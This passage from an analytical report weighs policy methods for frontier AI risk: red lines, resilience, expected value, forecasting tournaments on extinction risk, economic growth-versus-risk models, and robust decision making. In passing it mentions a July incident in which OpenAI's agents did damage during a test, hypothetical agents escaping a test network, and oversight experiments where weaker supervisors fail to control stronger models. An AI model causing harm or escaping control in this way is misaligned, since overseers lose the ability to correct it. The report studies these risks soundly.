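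A month earlier, another group of public figures had proposed banning only specific uses and behaviours. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, led by Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross under any circumstances. The campaign does not endorse a particular list, but possible red lines include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. According to the OECD, the campaign began with more than 200 prominent supporters and 50 organisations. It now has over 300 prominent supporters, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and over 90 organisations.

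A red line prohibits the most dangerous options and can be combined with conditions on the rest. It is easiest to enforce when inspectors can recognise a violation. A ban on giving AI control of nuclear launches is fairly clear, but inspectors enforcing a ban on "uncontrolled" hacking agents would need reliable tests to identify them.

Governments seem unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits with independent verification. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that later that month President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards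 within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal whose timetable runs well beyond the campaign's deadline.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Some researchers who take the risks seriously think restricting models is the wrong priority. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work no matter who has the models.

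Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the fullest version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and competitors can catch up within months. Governments that relied on keeping dangerous models out of reach would have to add more and more restrictions, perhaps on open-weight models and even on researchers' movements. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

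Kapoor and Narayanan would rather protect the likely targets of attacks. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures also help against attackers who do not use AI. Software tools have long been better than people at finding certain security flaws, and defenders learned to use these tools without governments banning them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that the US government has been poor at funding this kind of work.

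Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strong for harms that society can survive and learn from, which includes most cyberattacks. It is weaker for the irreversible harms that concern Taleb and colleagues, because nobody can recover from extinction or patch a system after permanently losing control of it. Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restrictions burden toolmakers rather than the criminals who misuse the tools. That objection does not apply to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents did the damage during the company's own test.

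The two approaches are also less opposed than they appear. Kapoor and Narayanan consider testing before release a relatively modest intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They would probably object much more to a halt than to conditions such as testing.

### The cost of waiting

Opponents of precaution also argue that delay harms people. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, so keeping them off the road causes more deaths. If a medicine would save 50,000 people a year, a halt that delayed it by two years would lead to 100,000 deaths. These victims are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them, and a precautionary principle that ignored them would deserve Sunstein's criticism.

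Accepting some losses from delay is justified because society can resume work on a delayed technology but cannot reverse some catastrophes. Some defenders argue instead that a government's duty not to cause harm is stronger than its duty to provide benefits, but that is little comfort to someone who dies waiting for a treatment. The argument from irreversibility is better, but it does not justify unlimited losses, so a halt needs a realistic way to end.

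The harm from delaying a new model also depends on how quickly it would have produced benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations adapt slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If trials are the main bottleneck, holding a model back for six months might delay its medical benefits by less than six months. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that attackers do not have to wait for hospitals or regulators to adapt. On their assumptions, holding a model back briefly could therefore delay misuse more than it delays benefits, provided that defenders use the time.

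## Expected value and what it recommends for frontier AI

Unlike strict precaution, an expected value calculation needs a probability for every outcome. Nobody has frequency data for an AI catastrophe, which seems to rule the method out. Its supporters reply that anyone who chooses consistently already acts on a probability, whether or not they have written it down.

### Why a probability is always available

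Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg challenged with his urn example, made the classic argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). One of his axioms is that a rational person can rank any two options, and another is that the ranking ignores any outcome the two options share. In the urn example, a yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair, so raising that payment from nothing to $100 should not change anyone's choice. Savage proved that a person who obeys all his axioms behaves as if they had a single set of probabilities and picked the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the person values an outcome.

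An adviser could find such a probability by offering bets. Suppose a minister will not say how likely it is that AI agents will escape from a test network next year. The adviser offers the minister a choice between $100 if they escape and $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 1,000 balls is red. If the minister prefers the urn when it holds 50 red balls but prefers the bet on an escape when it holds 20, the minister's probability lies between 2% and 5%.

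A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something. Inconsistent beliefs can cost money. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a group of AI agents will escape, and also a 60% chance that they won't, would be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the agents escape and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they don't. They would spend $1.20 to get back $1.

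Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that Savage's framework requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. One minister can put the probability at 0.1% and another at 30% without either breaking a rule, so Savage's proof does not show that either number is well founded. The proof also assumes that a person can rank any two options, which defenders of precaution say is sometimes impossible under deep uncertainty.

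The practical version of the argument is harder to reject, because a government that refuses to name a probability still has to choose a policy. In the invented case at the start of this topic, safeguards have the highest expected value only if the probability is between about 0.37% and 3.4%. A regulator who accepts those payoffs and requires safeguards, but calls the probability unknowable, is acting as if it lay in that range. Stating the probability at least lets other people question it.

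### Break-even probabilities and Posner's inverse method

Officials can use such thresholds without agreeing on a probability. They work out the probability at which the best choice changes, then ask whether the true probability is clearly above or below it. An AI risk modeller, in a comment on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends finding these thresholds first, because people care about the probability of doom mainly when it affects a specific decision.

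In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner inferred the probability implied by a government's spending on preventing a disaster by dividing that spending by the size of the loss. A government that spends $1 billion to avert a loss of $100 billion is acting as if the probability were 1%.

Suppose the United States spent $1 billion a year to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, a value that American agencies commonly use, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion. The spending would equal the expected loss if the probability of the catastrophe were about 1 in 3.4 million a year. By expected value, anyone who thinks the risk is higher than that should want to spend more.

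Posner's simple version assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only 1% of the risk, the implied probability would be a hundred times higher, or 1 in 34,000. A low implied probability may also mean that officials have never thought about the hazard, so the method is more useful for showing that a government's decisions are inconsistent than for finding out what it believes.

### The value of waiting

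When a choice cannot be undone, a simple comparison of expected values can favour acting too soon. If the same invented regulator faces a 0.3% probability that the hazard is real, proceeding without safeguards has an expected value of 0.997 × 100 − 0.003 × 10,000 = 69.7, the best of the three original options. But suppose the regulator could wait a year, lose a tenth of the benefits, and learn from a study whether the hazard is real.

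| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Proceed now | 69.7 |
| Wait, with a study that always detects a real hazard | 89.7 |
| Wait, with a study that detects it half the time | 74.7 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 59.7 |

The case for delay depends on what people will learn during it. Waiting is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1% if it allows a perfect study, but it is a waste if no study is done.

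Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if AI might transform society, governments have an overwhelmingly strong reason to keep their regulatory options open. The economist Joshua Gans finds that holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance. His argument works for harms that courts can compensate, but not for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue.

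### What forecasters say about AI

The probabilities for AI come mostly from judgement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, which researchers call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, so two people's figures may refer to different events.

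The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known attempt to improve on such guesses, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later debated them with the other group. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so they paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

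Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups differed most about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report these figures for extinction caused by AI:

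| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed participants' minds. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for support for their existing beliefs. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

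The sample may also have biased the results. Commenters on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

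By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

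This is some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. It does not show who is right about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control very capable AI. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, although the group median did better than most individuals.

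### Newer surveys

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which describes an earlier round that spring, reports that panellists had within nine months raised their expectations of AI's overall impact. Forecasters do respond to events, but these events concerned what AI can do rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe.

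*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changes. A catastrophic outcome meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

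The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a single event that costs $100 billion or kills just 50 people. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The risks in Noetel's survey overlap, and some of the losses could build up gradually, but that hardly seems enough to explain why two expert panels gave such different answers to similar questions less than a year apart.

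*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. This does not settle the matter either, because learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

### Attempts to calculate the risk

Some researchers have tried to replace opinion with a model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, using four games that included a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They assumed a gap in ability like that between two chess players when the stronger expects to score about 91%. With that gap, the best chain of supervisors succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and less than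 14% in the other three.

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very advanced AI, and has estimated it at about 90%. The experiments, which test whether a supervisor loses a game, are relevant to this probability, but the steps from losing a game to losing control of the world are as speculative as those in any other forecast.

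*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) breaks the danger into a tree of possible pathways and lets users enter their own probabilities. Users can then see which assumptions their total depends on, much as reactor engineers could with fault trees. But the engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves, and there are no equivalent figures for AI. The tree also leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of.

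*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests using two numbers instead of a single probability. It gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, and could be as high as 4 in 6 if all three hidden sides also have stars. The lower figure is called the belief and the higher one the plausibility, and the gap between them shows how much is unknown. Someone who has to bet on the die must still pick a point in that range or use a different decision rule.

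### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic: similar past cases, a trend, or a theory. There are no similar past cases. A trend in deaths from today's AI would not help much because, as the blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, people are worried about future systems. And there is no theory of how AI and its governance will develop comparable to the physics that predicts asteroid impacts.

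A forecaster's track record cannot show skill at estimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who differs only in giving 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

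They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. Finally, they argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject.

A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a prediction about something unprecedented. Expert guesses can also be too low. Judging by the later record, the estimate from the poll on reactor accidents was too low by a factor of more than 500.

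*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that explicit forecasts make people accountable and can complement scenarios. The argument is convincing for milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, although the Olympiad result shows that skilled forecasters can get these badly wrong too. It does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about very small probabilities.

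Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these figures should be treated as a measurement. But they want governments to adopt policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That standard rules out any costly measure whose only benefit is preventing extinction. Ruling out such measures makes sense only if the probability of extinction is below the break-even point, and their argument does not show that it is. Their objection about legitimacy is stronger, because it would apply even if the forecasts were accurate.

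### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected value can be hard to use even when people agree on the probabilities. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about climate change, now known as the dismal theorem, that the expected loss can be infinite if extreme outcomes become less likely too slowly as they get worse.

Let c be consumption as a fraction of today's level, and let utility be −1/c, a standard form in economics. Each tenfold fall in consumption then makes utility ten times more negative. Each further tenfold fall is a hundred times less likely than the one before in the thin-tailed case below, but only ten times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

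| Consumption falls to | Utility | Thin-tailed probability | Contribution | Fat-tailed probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1% | −0.1 | 1% | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | −100 | 0.01% | −0.01 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | −1,000 | 0.0001% | −0.001 | 0.01% | −0.1 |

The thin-tailed contributions add up to about −0.11 however far the table continues, but the fat-tailed ones add another −0.1 with every row, so their sum has no limit.

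Weitzman showed that a lack of data can itself produce fat tails. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known average and spread, a result five standard deviations above the average has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate the average and spread from ten observations, the probability of a result that far above the average rises to about 1 in 2,000. Analysts have even less data on an unprecedented hazard.

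The theorem depends on utility falling without limit as consumption approaches zero. Setting a floor on utility makes the expected loss finite, but the result then depends on where the floor is set. With a floor of −1,000, the fat-tailed total is about −0.3, and with a floor of −1,000,000 it is about −0.6. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result also requires very fat tails and a society that cannot learn and react in time. That last condition is unlikely to hold for slow warming but could hold for a sudden loss of control over AI.

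### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Setting a minimum for one generation's loss does not limit how many generations a calculation can include. Kent's calculation about colliders allowed for 10^17 future lives. Suppose one policy would certainly save a million people, while another would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 billion. With that many future lives, the second policy would save 10^17 × 10^-10 = 10 million lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first. But nobody could tell whether it lowered the risk by that amount or raised it.

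Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. One solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but the ignored risks still add up when people take them repeatedly.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to find a good stopping point. In their example, a person who is certain to save a million people is repeatedly offered the chance to save ten times as many, each time with a chance of success 1% smaller than the last. Each trade looks excellent. After a thousand trades, the chance of success is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so nearly everyone who made them would save nobody. To avoid this, a person must at some step refuse a tenfold gain because of a 1% drop in the chance of success, or accept that a series of improvements can lead to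 something worse.

The problem is less serious for AI as a whole than for a single project that might change the risk slightly, because most published estimates of the total risk are not tiny. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments do not need to count distant generations to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it. They add that giving full weight to the distant future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments cannot demand.

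### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. His answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption has only a limited value.

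Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption. With γ = 2 and today's consumption as 1, the utility of a year is then 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones adds up future years, giving later ones less weight:

1. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the total is 325.
2. With AI, it grows by 10% a year and the total is about 342, provided that humanity survives.
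3. AI is worth the risk δ only if (1 − δ) × 342 is greater than 325, so δ must be below 4.9%.

If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the second total would be 458 and the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. The table shows the largest one-off extinction risk that is acceptable in Jones's model under different assumptions.

| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
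|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, with more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate, with more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

More concern for future people can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, that concern makes extinction count as worse, so the acceptable risk falls. If AI doubles lifespans, future generations would live longer too, and the acceptable risk rises to a 91% chance of extinction. Many people would take this result as a reason to reject the model. Jones notes that in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

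In a simpler version, where AI brings 10% growth and a risk of extinction for as long as people use it, the best plan depends just as much on the probability. With γ = 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best plan is to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the risk is 2% a year, the best plan is to stop immediately. Jones adds that poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so they would be more willing to take the risk.

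The main version compares using AI now with never using it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing to work on safety, a more realistic alternative. In Jones's results for γ = 2, no change in lifespans and a 4% risk, using AI now scores 328 and never using it scores 325. If ten years of safety research cut the risk to 2%, waiting would score about 331 and beat both. If the research did not reduce the risk, waiting would score just under 325.

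### How much to spend on safety

A government that permits AI can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same $10 million value of a life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a death risk of roughly 0.3% from COVID-19.

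In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best amount to 29.5% of GDP a year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

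By Jones's rough formula, spending in the main example breaks even at a risk of about a third of 1% over the decade. If the tournament's forecasts are spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.05%. Only the experts' figure would be high enough to justify spending.

The effect of spending on the risk is at least as uncertain. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari praised the paper as bold and transparent but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs. Nobody has measured what a billion dollars of safety research achieves, and 15.8% of GDP would be far more than today's safety researchers could usefully spend.

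### How fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast to adopt a new technology rather than treating adoption as a single yes-or-no decision. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

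In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where harm would be smallest, then speed up adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points.

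If the technology raises growth by 1.8 percentage points, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also gives up little compared with the enormous benefits that would come later. When the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

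In the model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors, or a ban on use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If early use teaches people how to make it safe, adoption should be faster. Years without a disaster are less reassuring for frontier AI than in the model, because companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones.

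### One model, three options

These economic models concern AI as a whole, but the government has to decide about one new frontier model. An invented example shows how the option with the highest expected value depends on the inputs. Suppose the new model would save 200,000 lives if the government permits it freely and 160,000 if the government imposes conditions, which delay some uses. The probability of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people is p if the model is permitted freely and a quarter of p under conditions. Halting the model would save nobody but would remove the risk.

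Imposing conditions is better than free permission when the expected deaths the conditions prevent, 0.75 × p × 8 billion, exceed the 40,000 they cause. A halt is better than conditions when the additional expected deaths it prevents, 0.25 × p × 8 billion, exceed the additional 160,000 it causes. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Permit if p is below | Halt if p is above |
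|---|---|---|
| 200,000 lives saved | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 100 million lives saved | 1 in 300 | 1 in 25 |
| 200,000 lives saved, 10^17 future lives at stake | 1 in 1.9 trillion | 1 in 160 billion |

Between the two thresholds, the government should permit the model under conditions.

Suppose developers train 1,000 such models this century and each carries an equal share of the total risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% is then about 1 in 260,000 for each model, which favours free permission in the first row. The tournament's AI experts, at 3%, imply 1 in 33,000, which favours conditions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The higher figure implies 1 in 10,000, which favours a halt. All three estimates favour free permission with 100 million lives saved, and a halt with future lives included.

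A supporter of expected value can say that a method should behave this way, because it shows which inputs people need to argue about. But a developer and a campaigner can each choose defensible inputs and get the answer they wanted. The forecasts also account for any safeguards that forecasters think governments will impose, so the risk from a model with no safeguards could be higher than the forecasts suggest.

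Competitors also change the result. If other companies would build similar models, so that halting one company left a fifth of the original risk in place, a halt would remove only slightly more risk than conditions would. In the first row, a halt would then be the best choice only at probabilities above 1 in 2,500. If a quarter or more of the risk remained, a halt would never be the best choice.

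The table treats the decision as final, so it understates the value of conditions that include testing and triggers. If early tests showed that the model was more dangerous than expected, the government could still halt it before wide release. The option to halt is worth most when the tests are likely to find the danger in time, and worth nothing if the catastrophe could happen during the tests.

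## Robust decision making and what it recommends for frontier AI

An expected value calculation can favor any of the three options for a new AI model, depending on whose forecast the government believes. Robust decision making avoids choosing between forecasts. Analysts look for the circumstances in which a plan would fail and then improve it, so people who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on what to do.

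The method grew out of an argument at RAND. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics there challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight rather than predictions. RAND researchers later found a use for models that nobody trusts to predict. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

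### The method step by step

1. The people involved list their options, the uncertainties and their measures of success, and choose a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each option through many futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertainties, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
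4. They revise the option to cope with those conditions, often by adding triggers.
5. They compare the remaining options, show what each one gives up, and repeat the earlier steps if necessary.

Finding the failure conditions usually takes a computer. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study of water supply in southern California with 16 uncertain inputs and 500 simulated futures. A plan counted as failing in a future if some alternative beat it by more than a set amount. Using only three of the inputs, an algorithm found two simple descriptions of the futures in which the main plan failed, one where it built too little and one where it built too much. The descriptions were simple enough for officials to understand, but they lost some accuracy. They covered 75% of the failures, and the plan succeeded in almost 40% of the futures that fitted them.

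### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. A 1922 agreement divided 15 million acre-feet a year among seven American states, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre to a depth of one foot.) In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, began a study of the river's next 50 years, using RAND's method.

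The team combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, for a total of 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Nevada-Arizona border, above 1,000 feet. Another was to let an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow from the upper states to the lower ones.

Existing management failed in many of these futures. The lower states were vulnerable if the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet and the river also had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The historical record contained such conditions. In the warmer climates the team simulated, these conditions could return even if slightly more rain and snow fell than in the past.

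The team then tested four packages of measures. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next measure on the list if they had fallen too low. When supply declined, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater consistently helped. The states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret. In follow-up work, Evan Bloom calculated that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, all the measures in the study together would probably not be enough.

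The Bureau of Reclamation used similar methods for the rules that apply after 2026. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) compares plans by the range of river flows in which they meet their goals and the flows in which they fail. The bureau chose an approach without probabilities because scientists disagree on how likely each pattern of flow is.

In its final analysis, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation judged that the existing 2007 rules were not robust enough. It also warned that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. After four years of talks, the seven states had still not agreed on long-term rules. On 21 August, just after both reservoirs reached record lows, the Interior Department (2026) imposed a ten-year framework with detailed rules for only the first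 two years. Hager (2026), in *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona*, reports that cities around Phoenix and Tucson will lose most.

The 2012 study correctly identified the main weakness, but a long dry spell was unsurprising because the river had been in drought since 2000. The states' failure to agree is a more serious problem for the method, which is meant to produce agreement on decisions without agreement on forecasts. The states were arguing about who should lose water, which simulations cannot settle.

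### Using a range of probabilities

Other methods for deep uncertainty keep some probabilities. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a person who cannot settle on one set of probabilities should use several. For each option, the person calculates the expected value under every set and keeps the lowest result. The person then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest.

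This rule explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn, where 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A $100 bet on red has an expected value of $33, while a bet on black could be worth anything from nothing to $67, so the rule picks red. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67, while a bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as $33, so the rule picks black or yellow.

The rule also applies to the expected value example for the AI model. Free permission saves 200,000 lives. Conditions save 160,000 but cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people to a quarter of what it is under free permission. The forecasts implied that the risk under free permission is between 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 10,000 per model.

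| Option | Expected lives saved, lowest risk | Expected lives saved, highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 169,000 | −600,000 | 600,000 |
| Permit under conditions | 152,000 | −40,000 | 40,000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 169,000 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule favours a halt, because the other two options both have a negative worst result. Minimising the largest regret favours conditions. The worst-case rule in effect lets the most pessimistic forecaster decide. If the government dropped the highest forecast, so that the range ended at 1 in 33,000, the worst result for conditions would be about +99,000, and the worst-case rule would also favour conditions.

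### Info-gap theory and its critic

The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents robust decision making alongside four related approaches. One of them, info-gap theory, comes from the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim. An analyst using it starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before an option might miss that minimum. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

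Suppose the best estimate of the risk from the AI model is 1 in 100,000, and the government wants to save at least 50,000 lives in expectation. Free permission meets this target until the risk reaches 1.9 times the estimate. Permission with conditions meets it until the risk reaches 5.5 times the estimate, so it is more robust. A halt never meets the target because it saves nobody.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap theory is maximin under another name, applied only near an estimate. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be wildly wrong, and a search that starts there may never reach the true value. Ben-Haim replied that maximin needs a known worst case, whereas his method only measures how much error a plan can survive. Sniedovich is right that the calculation can be rewritten as maximin, but that alone does not make it useless. His point about the starting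 estimate is more damaging. If the government had started from 1 in 10,000, both free permission and conditions would have missed the target even with no allowance for error.

### Plans that change course

Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed adaptive pathways for Dutch water planning. They draw a plan like a metro map, on which each line is a policy. A line ends where the policy would no longer meet its goals, for example because the sea has risen too far for a flood barrier. Planners must switch to another line before that point. The map also shows which early decisions would rule out later ones.

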